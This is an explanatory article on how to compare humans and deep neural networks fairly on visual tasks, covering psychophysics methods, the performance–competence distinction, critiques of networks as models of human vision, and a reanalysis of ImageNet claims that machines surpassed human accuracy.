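# Fair comparison of humans and deep neural networks on visual tasks

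## How people and networks are tested on images

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a deep neural network on pictures covered in one kind of noise. The network then recognised objects in such pictures better than people did. On pictures with another kind of noise, which looks much the same to people, it scored close to chance.

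Researchers in computer vision and the psychology of perception both compare people and networks on visual tasks. Engineers do so to learn whether a network is good enough for a job that people do now. Vision scientists do so because a network that handles images the way people do might serve as a working model of human sight, which they could use for experiments that can't be run on volunteers. Both groups need to know how people and networks are tested, and the two fields use different terms.

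### How a network takes a test

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. An image goes in as a grid of numbers. Each layer of units combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives one score for each category. A program sets the weights through training. It feeds the network images that people have labelled with category names, measures how far the scores are from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

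The images a network learns from are its training set. A high score on them proves little, since a large enough network can memorise them. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a set of lecture notes that an AI model largely wrote, describes a network trained on 12 noisy images of plus signs and circles. It got all 12 right, but only 72.7% of 150 new ones, where guessing gives about 50%. Testers therefore score a network on a test set, which contains only images that were not used in its training. The best-known claims that machines match people at recognising objects come from the ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the contest's organisers kept the test labels private.

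The scores from the last layer can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into shares that add up to one: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. Take a network with three categories and one picture:

| Category | Score | e to the power of the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
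| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.260 |
| Truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The network's answer is the category with the largest share, here "dog". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the answer would be the same without it. A network is not necessarily right 70% of the time when its top share is 0.7, although people tend to read the shares as probabilities.

The shares must add up to one, so some category always gets the largest share, even when the picture shows none of the categories or nothing at all. ResNet-152, one of the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, answered "bottle" for almost every picture under heavy noise. To get a single share for "dog", the team added up the shares of the more than one hundred dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They did the same for 15 other everyday categories and took the largest sum as the network's answer. If a network gives 0.30 to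 "tabby cat" and 0.25 each to "beagle" and "German shepherd", this pooling changes its answer from cat to dog.

Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is not the correct label. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its first five guesses. ImageNet gives each photograph only one correct label, but a photograph of a desk may also show a lamp and a keyboard. Top-5 error penalizes a network less often for naming one of these other objects. Because top-5 is the easier test, an error rate is hard to interpret unless the report specifies which measure was used.

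The source of the test images matters just as much. Familiar test data come from the same source and process as the training images (called "i.i.d." or "in-distribution" in the literature). Shifted test data differ systematically from the training images ("out-of-distribution"). How much a shift lowers accuracy depends on the shift and on the network. Birchfield trained two networks to tell plus signs from circles using shapes near the centre of the image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. Both had perfect scores in training. On the corner shapes, one fell to 73.3%, while the other, a convolutional network, stayed at 100%.

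Three kinds of model recur in these comparisons. The oldest, the convolutional network, slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the whole image. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern learned in the centre when that pattern appears in a corner. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are examples. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates its description of every patch with a weighted mix of all the others. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to combine them. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in words. It still uses softmax, but over fragments of words, and builds its answer one fragment at a time. It has no fixed list of categories unless the question supplies one, so whoever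 scores the answers may have to decide whether "a puppy on a sofa" counts as "dog".

A network with a fixed list of outputs usually cannot perform a new task without further training. Fine-tuning means training all or part of an already trained network on examples of the new task, and it can work with few examples. In another of Birchfield's demonstrations, a network first learned to tell aeroplanes from cars, then learned to tell cats from trucks using 15 images of each. A new network trained on those 30 images alone averaged 63.6% accuracy on the test set. The already trained network reached 69.5% when only a new last layer was trained, and 76.7% when all the weights were trained.

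In zero-shot testing, the model receives no training examples of the task. Vision-language models suit this kind of testing because the tester can describe the task in words. But when a model was trained on a large part of the web, it can be hard to be sure that its training data contained nothing like the task.

### How a person takes a test

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses depend on the physical properties of what they see or hear. Its experiments are divided into trials. In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, each trial began with a small square in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, to fix the person's gaze. The image followed for 200 milliseconds, then a mask for another 200. Finally, 16 icons appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the person clicked on the category that fitted best. Each trial took 2.2 seconds, and a typical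 session of 1,280 trials took 47 minutes, excluding breaks. Participants had about ten minutes of practice first, and the instructions asked them to guess when unsure. A trial without a click counted as an error. This happened in 1.91% of trials on average, whereas networks give an answer for every image.

A mask is a noise pattern shown immediately after an image to cut short further visual processing of it. Without a mask, the brain can keep processing the image after it disappears from the screen. The networks in this study passed each image through their layers once, from input to output. The brief exposure and the mask limited people to roughly similar processing, as far as a display can.

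The 16 icons make this a forced-choice task, in which the answer must come from a fixed list. The alternative is free naming, in which people say whatever comes to mind. Most people shown a picture of a German shepherd will say "dog", and a tester using ImageNet's breed labels would mark that wrong for a reason that has little to do with eyesight. Forced choice removes that problem, but it lets people answer by elimination and choose a word they would never have offered unprompted. In a common variant, two-interval forced choice, people see two images one after the other and say which contained the target.

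Every forced choice has a chance level, the score that guessing would give. With 16 equally frequent categories it is 1/16, or 6.25%. In a two-interval task it is 50%. For a guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories it is 0.1% by the top-1 measure and 0.5% by the top-5 measure. The same raw score can therefore mean quite different things. One simple correction subtracts the chance level from the score and divides by the room that was left above chance:

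corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

When scores are corrected for chance, 50% accuracy gives a score of 0 in a two-way choice and about 0.47 in a 16-way choice. Answers that aren't random can also produce chance-level accuracy. In the 16-way choice, a network that labels every picture "bottle" is right 6.25% of the time if each category appears equally often.

### Too much credit and too little

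A score records behaviour on one occasion, while the tester usually wants to know about an ability. Psychologists call the behaviour performance and the ability competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that work on machines has neglected this distinction, and illustrates it with infants. Babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they know something about gravity. They still drop their toys as though they didn't, because they have poor control of their hands.

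A comparison can overestimate a machine's ability when a high score comes from something else, or underestimate it when an incidental obstacle lowers the score. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, calls these errors false positives and false negatives. He traces them to two habits familiar from the study of animal minds: attributing human qualities to other creatures without enough evidence, and refusing to recognise an ability unless it takes a human form.

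*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) compares people and a network on drawings in which a line either closed into a figure or stayed open, with stray lines scattered around it. People picked out the closed figure in a two-interval task 88.39% of the time. A ResNet-50, fine-tuned on such drawings, classified 99.95% of new ones correctly. These scores alone do not show that the network had learned what a closed figure is, or that it understood this better than people.

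The team then tested ResNet-50 on 15 altered versions of the drawings without further training. It did well on many of them, including those with curved outlines, but its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines changed in width or colour. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 90.52%. A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels square and so could not follow a whole outline, still reached close to 90% on the original drawings. It mostly identified open figures by a loose end on a short edge, so the drawings did not require the ability they were meant to test. ResNet-50 probably did not rely heavily on that clue, because it did well on some altered drawings that defeated the patch-based network. Funke and colleagues think that proving the network lacked the concept is about as hard as proving that it had it.

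Funke and colleagues' example of giving machines too little credit starts from an earlier experiment, in which researchers shrank or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The proportion of people who were right fell suddenly, by an average of 0.71 between the last recognisable crop and the next one down. For machine vision programs, the fall on the same crops was only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that the programs lacked features that human recognition depends on. But people's failures had determined where the cropping stopped. When Funke and colleagues used a network's own failures instead, the fall was 0.99. That figure measures a drop in one network's softmax share rather than in a proportion of people, so the sizes are not exactly comparable, but it is large enough to contradict the claim that machines show no such sudden fall.

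Language models have also been compared with people under unequal conditions. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a study in which people judged the grammar of deeply nested sentences better than models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, still cites testing practised people against zero-shot models as an example of an uneven comparison.

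Millière and Rathkopf also observe that researchers use the distinction between performance and competence to discount language models' good scores, but hardly ever to excuse bad ones. They attribute this to a reasonable wish to restrain hype, but object that a second bias does not correct the first. Buckner adds that critics often compare machines with an idealised person whom nobody has tested. Research on animals has had a similar problem. In some comparisons of humans with chimpanzees, the humans sat in the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas.

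## Deciding what a comparison is meant to show

Suppose a network correctly names the object in 96% of a set of photographs and a group of people does so in 94%. A reader could conclude that the network scores higher on these photographs, that it can recognise objects, or that it recognises objects the way people do. The first claim is about a score, the second about an ability and the third about a mechanism, and each needs different evidence.

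A claim about a score needs the least evidence. The tester must give people and the network the same images, score them by the same rule, describe the human participants, and include enough of them to tell a two-point gap from chance. For a claim about an ability, the tester also has to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of a line, and see whether the score drops. If the score is low, the tester has to check whether something unrelated to the ability caused it. For a claim about a mechanism, the tester has to alter one property of the images at a time and check whether people and the network respond in the same way.

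Which claim matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, lists several purposes, including finding a substitute for human labour and building a scientific model of the human mind. A company that wants to replace its human photo sorters with a network may not care how the network sorts, as long as the test photographs are like the ones it will be used on. A vision scientist may care almost entirely about how the network does the task.

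Accuracy alone can both overstate and understate a model's abilities in a single study. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a NeurIPS 2025 lecture, describes tests of people and three AI models on puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, then applies the rule to a new grid. Mitchell's group also asked for the rule in words. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models, which received the grids as rows of numbers, did so about 70% of the time. For their other correct grids, they gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. When the models received pictures instead, they did badly, but in some cases they stated the right rule and failed to apply it because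 they had misjudged the size of the grid.

### Finding out why a test was failed

Firestone is mainly concerned with failures. He borrows the distinction between performance and competence that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language. English speakers who know the grammar still get lost in a long nested sentence because their memory is limited. People who speak only English fail to understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge. A researcher can tell the two kinds of failure apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again.

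The infants who dropped their toys showed an ability when the test didn't depend on their hands, but Firestone also describes a case where removing a physical obstacle didn't reveal an ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never start to talk, perhaps because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who was raised by human parents alongside human children. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the rules for combining them into complex sentences. Since he didn't learn these rules even though signing doesn't require speech, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

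He draws three rules for comparing people with machines:

1. *Limit machines like humans.* A network reads every pixel in a file, while screens and eyes lose fine detail. A tester can pass the images through a model of the retina before the network receives them.
2. *Limit humans like machines.* If a network can answer only with the labels on its list, people can work from the same list.
3. *Fit the task to each.* Psychologists who study reward give rodents water, children stickers and adults money, because a rat paid in dollars would tell them nothing about how rats learn from rewards. In vision, people and networks may need different pictures.

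Firestone doesn't expect every study to follow all three. He wants the field to adopt the standard of developmental psychology, where anyone who claims a deep difference between infants and adults must either remove the likely obstacles or argue that they don't matter. As a warning, he cites Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely their answers and internal activity match those of people and monkeys. He points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

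### Three lists of rules

Funke and colleagues are concerned instead with what an experiment can reveal about how a system works, whether the system passes or fails. They propose five checks.

A fair comparison isolates the property under study, since people and networks differ in many ways, any of which might explain a result. It also aligns the conditions for both sides and states the differences that remain. Some differences always remain. For example, a network that processes each image in a single pass has no equivalent of a 200-millisecond display.

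Their third check is to separate necessary mechanisms from sufficient ones. An artificial network reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to turn. In people, the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks. The network had neither, so it must have produced the effect in another way. The fourth check is to test whether a mechanism also matters in other tasks and with other images. The fifth is to resist human bias, the habit of reading human motives or methods into whatever behaves in a familiar way. For example, observers have seen fear, aggression and love in the movements of imaginary vehicles that follow a few simple rules.

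Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) wrote *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* for engineers who need a human score but have never run an experiment on people. They give three principles: design the test with the differences between human and machine cognition in mind, match the trials and their difficulty, and follow good practice in psychology. This practice includes running a pilot study, randomizing the order of trials, checking that participants are paying attention, paying them fairly, and reporting how much they varied. Members of the research team should not be participants, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task.

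| Question | Firestone | Funke and colleagues | Cowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should conditions match? | Yes, by limiting either side | Yes, with remaining differences stated | Yes, including the trials |
| May the two sides get different images? | Yes, if the task requires it | Yes, if the same procedure selects them | Only if their main features match |
| How can a tester identify a mechanism? | No separate rule | Isolate it, consider alternatives, try other settings | No rule |
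| How should a tester collect human data? | No rule | No detailed rule | Detailed advice |

All three lists call for comparable conditions, but they differ on whether comparable means identical. Cowley and colleagues say their framework builds on Firestone's second and third rules, yet they want humans and networks to complete the same trials wherever possible, while his third rule allows different trials for each. Which approach is right depends on the claim being tested. "The network scores higher than people" means very little if the network had different pictures. But a test of whether recognition collapses suddenly as a picture shrinks needs separate pictures for humans and networks, as Funke and colleagues showed.

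Cowley and colleagues deal with bias for or against people. They acknowledge that bias for or against the machine needs separate attention and that performance may not always be the right thing to compare. Their own demonstration illustrates these limits. They tested 134 people and a network on computer-generated nonsense objects, so that nobody could draw on past experience. Five classes had five examples each, and a new class had only one.

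| Accuracy | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials, five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy trials, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard trials, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard trials, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The network did better than people on hard trials with five examples, but far worse whenever it had only one. It labelled each picture by finding the most similar stored examples, and it had five of every other class but only one of the new class. Cowley and colleagues attribute the drop to how the program handled this imbalance, so the drop is weak evidence that the network couldn't learn from a single example. Someone following Firestone would first try a fairer way of turning the network's internal representation of a picture into an answer.

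### An inflated picture of people

Critics often compare machines with an idealised person because of a bias that Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". People with this bias mistakenly treat human behaviour as the measure of a mental ability, and they exaggerate how well humans meet that measure. The exaggeration comes from tradition and from introspection, in which people feel that they reason calmly and know why they act.

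One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer. This suggests that people can explain their own answers, which experiments on "choice blindness" give reason to doubt. In these experiments, participants choose one of several options, and the experimenter distracts them and hands them a different one. Most then justify the choice they never made, often without noticing the switch. Buckner accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of a network than of a person, but opacity isn't a difference between the two if both are opaque.

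The remedy is to measure people on the test in question instead of assuming a score for them. The results can also favor people, who sometimes do better than expected. Exposing the bias removes a bad argument against the machine, but it does not show that networks and people think alike. Buckner says he is not trying to prove that they do.

He also sees a weakness in the appeal to competence. Researchers can define a competence broadly or narrowly, so an apparent dispute about evidence may be about what interests them. He is especially wary of words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics have held that networks don't really learn, because real learning requires the learner to be able to formally demonstrate what it has learned. By that definition, children don't really learn to walk or to recognise objects. A tester can avoid this problem by writing down, before seeing any results, what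 would count as having the ability.

### The case for taking differences at face value

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues dispute a claim about mechanism, the widespread view that networks are the best available models of human object recognition. Supporters of this view argue that networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model and best predict both people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues reply that good predictions don't establish a shared mechanism. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock, even though their internal mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

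They give an example in which this happened with networks. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, placed so that the patches alone were enough to identify the category. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the patches. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. For each system, they worked out how similar the activity was for different pairs of pictures, then measured how well the two patterns of similarity agreed. With the patches in certain positions, the agreement was as high as for a network trained on ordinary photographs, even though the first network relied on the patches rather than the objects.

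Bowers and colleagues also criticize rankings such as Brain-Score for averaging over all the images. If the original experimenters varied the images to test an idea, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings, the average hides the result. The rankings also depend heavily on the data. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from an early visual area, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110.

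Bowers and colleagues prefer to judge networks by controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one thing and observes the effect. In one experiment, people learned to recognise figures made of lines and then saw two kinds of altered figure. In the first kind, one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In the second, two lines had moved but all such relations were intact. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely the first, even though the second changed more pixels. Networks confused both kinds with the original, even after training on relations of this sort. Measuring accuracy on photographs would not have revealed this difference between people and networks.

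This evidence counts against the claim that today's networks see as people do. It has less bearing on whether networks can recognise objects, and none on whether people or networks score higher on a given set of photographs. Bowers and colleagues' requirement that a model account for the core properties of human vision is also hard to meet, because researchers do not agree on which properties those are.

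In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argue that it is often unclear which failures should lead anyone to reject a model. In crowding, an object becomes harder to recognise when others are close to it. Adding still more objects sometimes makes it easier to recognise again, which is known as uncrowding. Because objects seldom appear alone, Lonnqvist and colleagues think that any model of human vision has to show both effects. They don't require the same for visual illusions, because the causes of most illusions are unknown, people differ widely in how strongly they experience them, and some people aren't fooled by certain illusions at all. A network that doesn't reproduce an illusion may therefore lack something essential to human vision or only a quirk of it. Bowers and colleagues, by contrast, count illusions among the findings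 that modellers have wrongly neglected.

Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest treating networks as a separate visual species and studying how they differ from people for its own sake. Before networks succeeded, vision scientists disagreed about whether a system must separate an object from its background before recognising it. Networks recognise objects without an explicit separation step, so the step isn't strictly necessary. Uncrowding offers a clue to what people gain from it, because many networks don't show uncrowding but can do so once an explicit separation step is added. For this kind of research, a network that differs from people is more useful than one that resembles them, and researchers don't have to decide whether the difference is a defect.

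### When the excuses have to stop

Attributing a network's failures to performance limits is risky because a defender can always suggest another obstacle that nobody has removed yet. Firestone allows that Nim might one day learn language in a still more accommodating test. If no result could count against a machine, the distinction between performance and competence would be useless for comparing it with people.

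An excuse for a network's failure is testable if it names the obstacle and predicts what will happen without it. For example, people shown a picture of a cat with elephant skin call it a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. Firestone suggests that the networks could have used shape but that nothing in their training required it. Other researchers retrained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, and the networks did switch to shape.

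Bowers and colleagues report a harder test of the same idea. People and networks learned to sort new figures that differed in shape and in one other feature, such as the colour of a segment. People sorted by shape, and when shape was no guide, they couldn't learn to use some of the other features at all. Networks sorted by the other feature, even after earlier training had taught them to prefer shape, and even when the researchers froze 49 of a network's 50 layers so that the new task could not undo that training. If training history alone explained the difference between people and networks, the preference for shape should have carried over. A defender of that explanation can still say that one round of training is a poor match for years of human experience, but would then have to say how much training would be enough.

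Removing an obstacle also differs from supplying the ability. Nobody taught the infants about gravity between the two tests, whereas retraining a network changes its weights. A later success therefore shows that a network of this design can learn to rely on shape, but not that the original network already could. Passing the pictures through a model retina is closer to what happened with the infants, provided the tester doesn't change the rest of the network. Researchers should therefore state whether "the network" means one particular set of weights or everything the same design could learn.

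A tester who looks for hidden obstacles after every failure by the machine should look just as hard for shortcuts after every success, because investigating only the failures would bias the comparison in the machine's favor.

Firestone accepts one failure as real. Several convolutional networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. He applied his three rules, found no likely obstacle, and concluded that these networks lacked the ability. Soon afterwards, Funke and colleagues got a larger network to solve the same problems, although Bowers and colleagues object that its test images were very similar to its training images. Nobody had found a hidden obstacle in the earlier networks, so Firestone's conclusion about them may well be right. But some readers concluded more broadly that networks of this general type can't learn the task, and that conclusion doesn't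 hold.

### What one success or one failure can establish

A single success refutes the claim that no network can do a task. Wichmann and Geirhos call this use of networks proof of principle. For example, one network learned important parts of intuitive physics from visual input alone, which shows that the input contains enough information to learn them. This does not show that infants learn them in the same way. If the test allows a shortcut, the success shows only that a network can pass the test.

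A single failure proves much less about networks in general, because another design or a larger training set might succeed. Wichmann and Geirhos call any verdict on networks as models of human vision "a snapshot in time", and research on noisy and distorted pictures supports this view. The 2018 experiments tested three networks and found that people did far better on several kinds of distortion. A 2021 study of 52 networks found that those trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy overall, and two surpassed it, although none came close on blurred pictures. Many vision scientists were still working with old models. At their 2022 conference, 13 abstracts mentioned AlexNet, a network from 2012, and five mentioned transformers.

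If a network fails a fair test, that is enough reason not to use it, even if other networks would pass. A failure supports a conclusion about a whole class of networks only when there is a reason why every member must fail. For example, the patch-based network that Funke and colleagues used on their line drawings cannot learn to follow a whole outline with any amount of training, because it has no way to relate one patch to another.

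## Setting the correct answers and the scoring rule

The best-known claim that machines surpassed people at recognising images rests on ImageNet error rates of 5.1% for people and 4.94% for a set of networks. Both are top-5 error rates, which allow five guesses per image. Changing the official labels, or the rule for matching answers to them, can change which side scores better even if the answers stay the same.

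The organisers of the ImageNet contest could not afford to label every photograph in full. They typed the name of each category into search engines, then paid people online to confirm that the pictures contained the object. Each photograph therefore got a single label, usually the word that had found it. Russakovsky and colleagues made up for the missing labels by allowing five guesses per photograph, a measure called top-5 error. They also tried top-1 error, and a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the contest entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. That was a sensible way to rank networks, but it may not be a fair way to compare a network with a person.

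### One person and 1,500 photographs

To measure human performance, the organisers built a web page that showed one test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories. The list grouped similar categories together and showed 13 training images for each. The annotator, or person labelling the images, could scroll through the list or search it, and then picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that a suitable category existed. The team therefore relied on two annotators who practised first. A1 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, while A2 practised on 100 and labelled 258. They took about a minute per image on average, but some images of dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each.

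The famous 5.1% human error rate is that of one annotator, A1. Karpathy wrote on his labelling page that "our best annotators" reach this rate after a lot of training. Annotator A2's error rate was 12.0%. The team compared each annotator with GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, on the same images.

| Outcome | A1's images | A2's images |
|---|---|---|
| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
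| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Total | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The counts match the percentages. A1 failed on 46 + 30 = 76 of the 1,500 images (5.1%), and GoogLeNet failed on 72 + 30 = 102 (6.8%).

Russakovsky and colleagues used a test designed for two separate sets of images and calculated that a lead this large would arise by chance 2.2% of the time. A1 and GoogLeNet had the same images, so it is better to compare them only on the 118 that exactly one of them got wrong. If they were equally accurate, a split of 72 to 46 or better in A1's favour would occur about 1% of the time. A1 was therefore probably better than GoogLeNet at this task, while A2 was clearly worse. Whether A1 or A2 should represent people is a question about choosing participants.

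The team also estimated how well an "optimistic" human might do, using 204 images that both annotators had labelled. They counted an image as correct if either annotator got it right. Both annotators missed only five images, an error rate of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This figure is generous to people, because two annotators with five guesses each can name up to ten categories, while the network can name only five. On the other hand, the team thought that two of the five images had the wrong official label. With so few errors, the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 1% and 5%.

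One study gives three human error rates: 12.0%, 5.1% and 2.4%. A network with an error rate of 4.94% does better than the first two but worse than the third.

The team also went through A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand and estimated their causes. The table leaves out the less common causes.

| Cause of the error | A1 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar animals or objects apart | 28 | 7 |
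| Not knowing that the category was on the list | 18 | 0 |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | 0 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

Some of these errors had little to do with eyesight. A1 got 18 images wrong by overlooking a category, though it was usually clear that the category applied once someone pointed it out. Without those errors, A1's error rate would have been about 3.9%. The rule of one label per image led to 24 errors for GoogLeNet but only 12 for A1. People can often guess which object the photographer cared about.

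### Sixteen hundredths of a point

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) averaged the outputs of six networks and reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, which they presented as the first published result to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images (a separate set with public labels that developers use to check their progress), so none of the networks had beaten A1 on its own.

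The gap between 5.1% and 4.94% is 0.16 percentage points. A1 labelled a random sample of the test images, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057, or 0.57 points

The gap between A1 and the networks is less than a third of the standard error of A1's error rate. A1's error rate on the whole test set could plausibly have been anything from 4.0% to 6.2%. The networks' figure is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.07 points, because it comes from all 100,000 test images. A1 made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images. With 74, the human error rate would have been 4.93%, and the headline claim that the networks did better would have been false. The organisers found five wrong labels among the 1,500 images, although wrong labels count against both A1 and the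 networks.

Labelling more images would hardly have settled the matter. If A1 and the six networks disagreed about as often as A1 and GoogLeNet did, it would take about 118,000 images to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that a gap of 0.16 points was not due to chance. That is more images than the test set contains, and labelling that many at a minute each would take roughly 2,000 hours.

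The result is best read as a tie between one well-practised person and six combined networks. The networks clearly beat A2, whose error rate was 12.0%. He and colleagues were more careful than many who repeated their claim. They described how A1 had worked and wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their own networks missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

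### What five guesses hide

ImageNet has five categories of turtle. A network that recognises turtles but can't tell the kinds apart can list all five and score 100% on turtle pictures by the top-5 rule. By the top-1 rule it would score about 20%. A turtle expert would score 100% by either rule, so top-5 scoring makes the expert and the network look equal. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, use the turtles to argue that allowing five guesses can make a fine distinction trivial. Five guesses help much less with dogs, because they cover few of the roughly 120 breeds.

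Top-1 scoring, by contrast, can mark reasonable answers as wrong. For example, the official label for an ImageNet photograph of a wedding party in front of a fence is "picket fence", so "gown", "suit" and "bow tie" all count as wrong, although they describe what most people would notice first.

Shankar and colleagues preferred to list every correct label for each picture and allow one guess, a measure they call multi-label accuracy. To make the lists, three of them took the top guesses of 72 networks on 40,683 photographs and judged 182,597 different guesses right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label. For the typical network, top-1 accuracy was 8.9 points lower than multi-label accuracy, and top-5 accuracy was 7.4 points higher. These differences are about fifty times the gap behind the 2015 claim. They matter less when they affect both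 sides equally, and the ranking of the networks changed little from one measure to another, but we can't assume that they affect people and networks equally.

### Five trained people

The team then tested people under the new rule. Five labellers, all authors of the study, practised on 3,000 images and trained separately on groups they found hard, such as terriers and monkeys. They consulted a dog-show judge and wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. During the test they had the guide and 100 example pictures per category, whereas A1 had only 13. Each person labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set whose makers had closely followed the original procedure. This typically took each person 36 hours.

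| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best network of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

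On the ImageNet photographs, the best network beat two of the five people and lost to three. The people averaged 95.2%, and the network scored 95.5%. Labeller E's lead over the network is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but E was the best of five people, so part of that lead is probably luck. The fair summary is again that people and the best network are about equal on these photographs, five years after the first claim that a network had outperformed people.

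All five people beat the best network on the 590 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories that are objects rather than living things. The best person led by about 4 points on ImageNet and 11 on ImageNetV2. The ten photographs that every human labeller got wrong showed nine dogs and a monkey, while the 27 that all 72 networks got wrong were mostly of objects. An overall score therefore depends heavily on how many dog breeds the test contains. The organisers added 90 dog categories in 2012 to test finer distinctions, which also made the test harder for people.

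On ImageNetV2, each person's score changed by less than one point, but the best network's score fell by 5.9 points. A tester who had used only the original ImageNet photographs would have reported a draw and missed the clear human win on the new ones.

Shankar and colleagues report that all five labellers did better than the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points. The scoring rule was different from the one behind the 2015 result, and the labellers had trained much harder than A1. The study can't show how much each difference contributed to the apparent reversal. Labellers A, B and C had also helped to draw up the lists of correct answers, although they then stayed away from the images for six months. Memory can't fully explain the human scores, since D and E had never seen the test images and E came first.

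### How many labels are wrong

The official labels discussed so far have mostly been incomplete, but some are plainly false. The people who checked the original labels judged one category at a time, and a poor label can look plausible until someone sees a better one. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill". They kept the original label wherever all their networks agreed with it. Five people then judged each of the other 24,889 photographs, with up to eight candidate labels at a time, some of them suggested by networks. By the new labels, the original ones were right 90.02% of the time. Two networks scored about 90.5%, so they predicted the new human judgements slightly better than the official labels did.

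Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 photographs whose labels seemed wrong based on a network's predictions. Five online workers checked each photograph, and they did not confirm the official label as the single right answer for 2,916 of them. Experts also examined a sample of the photographs that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of that sample.

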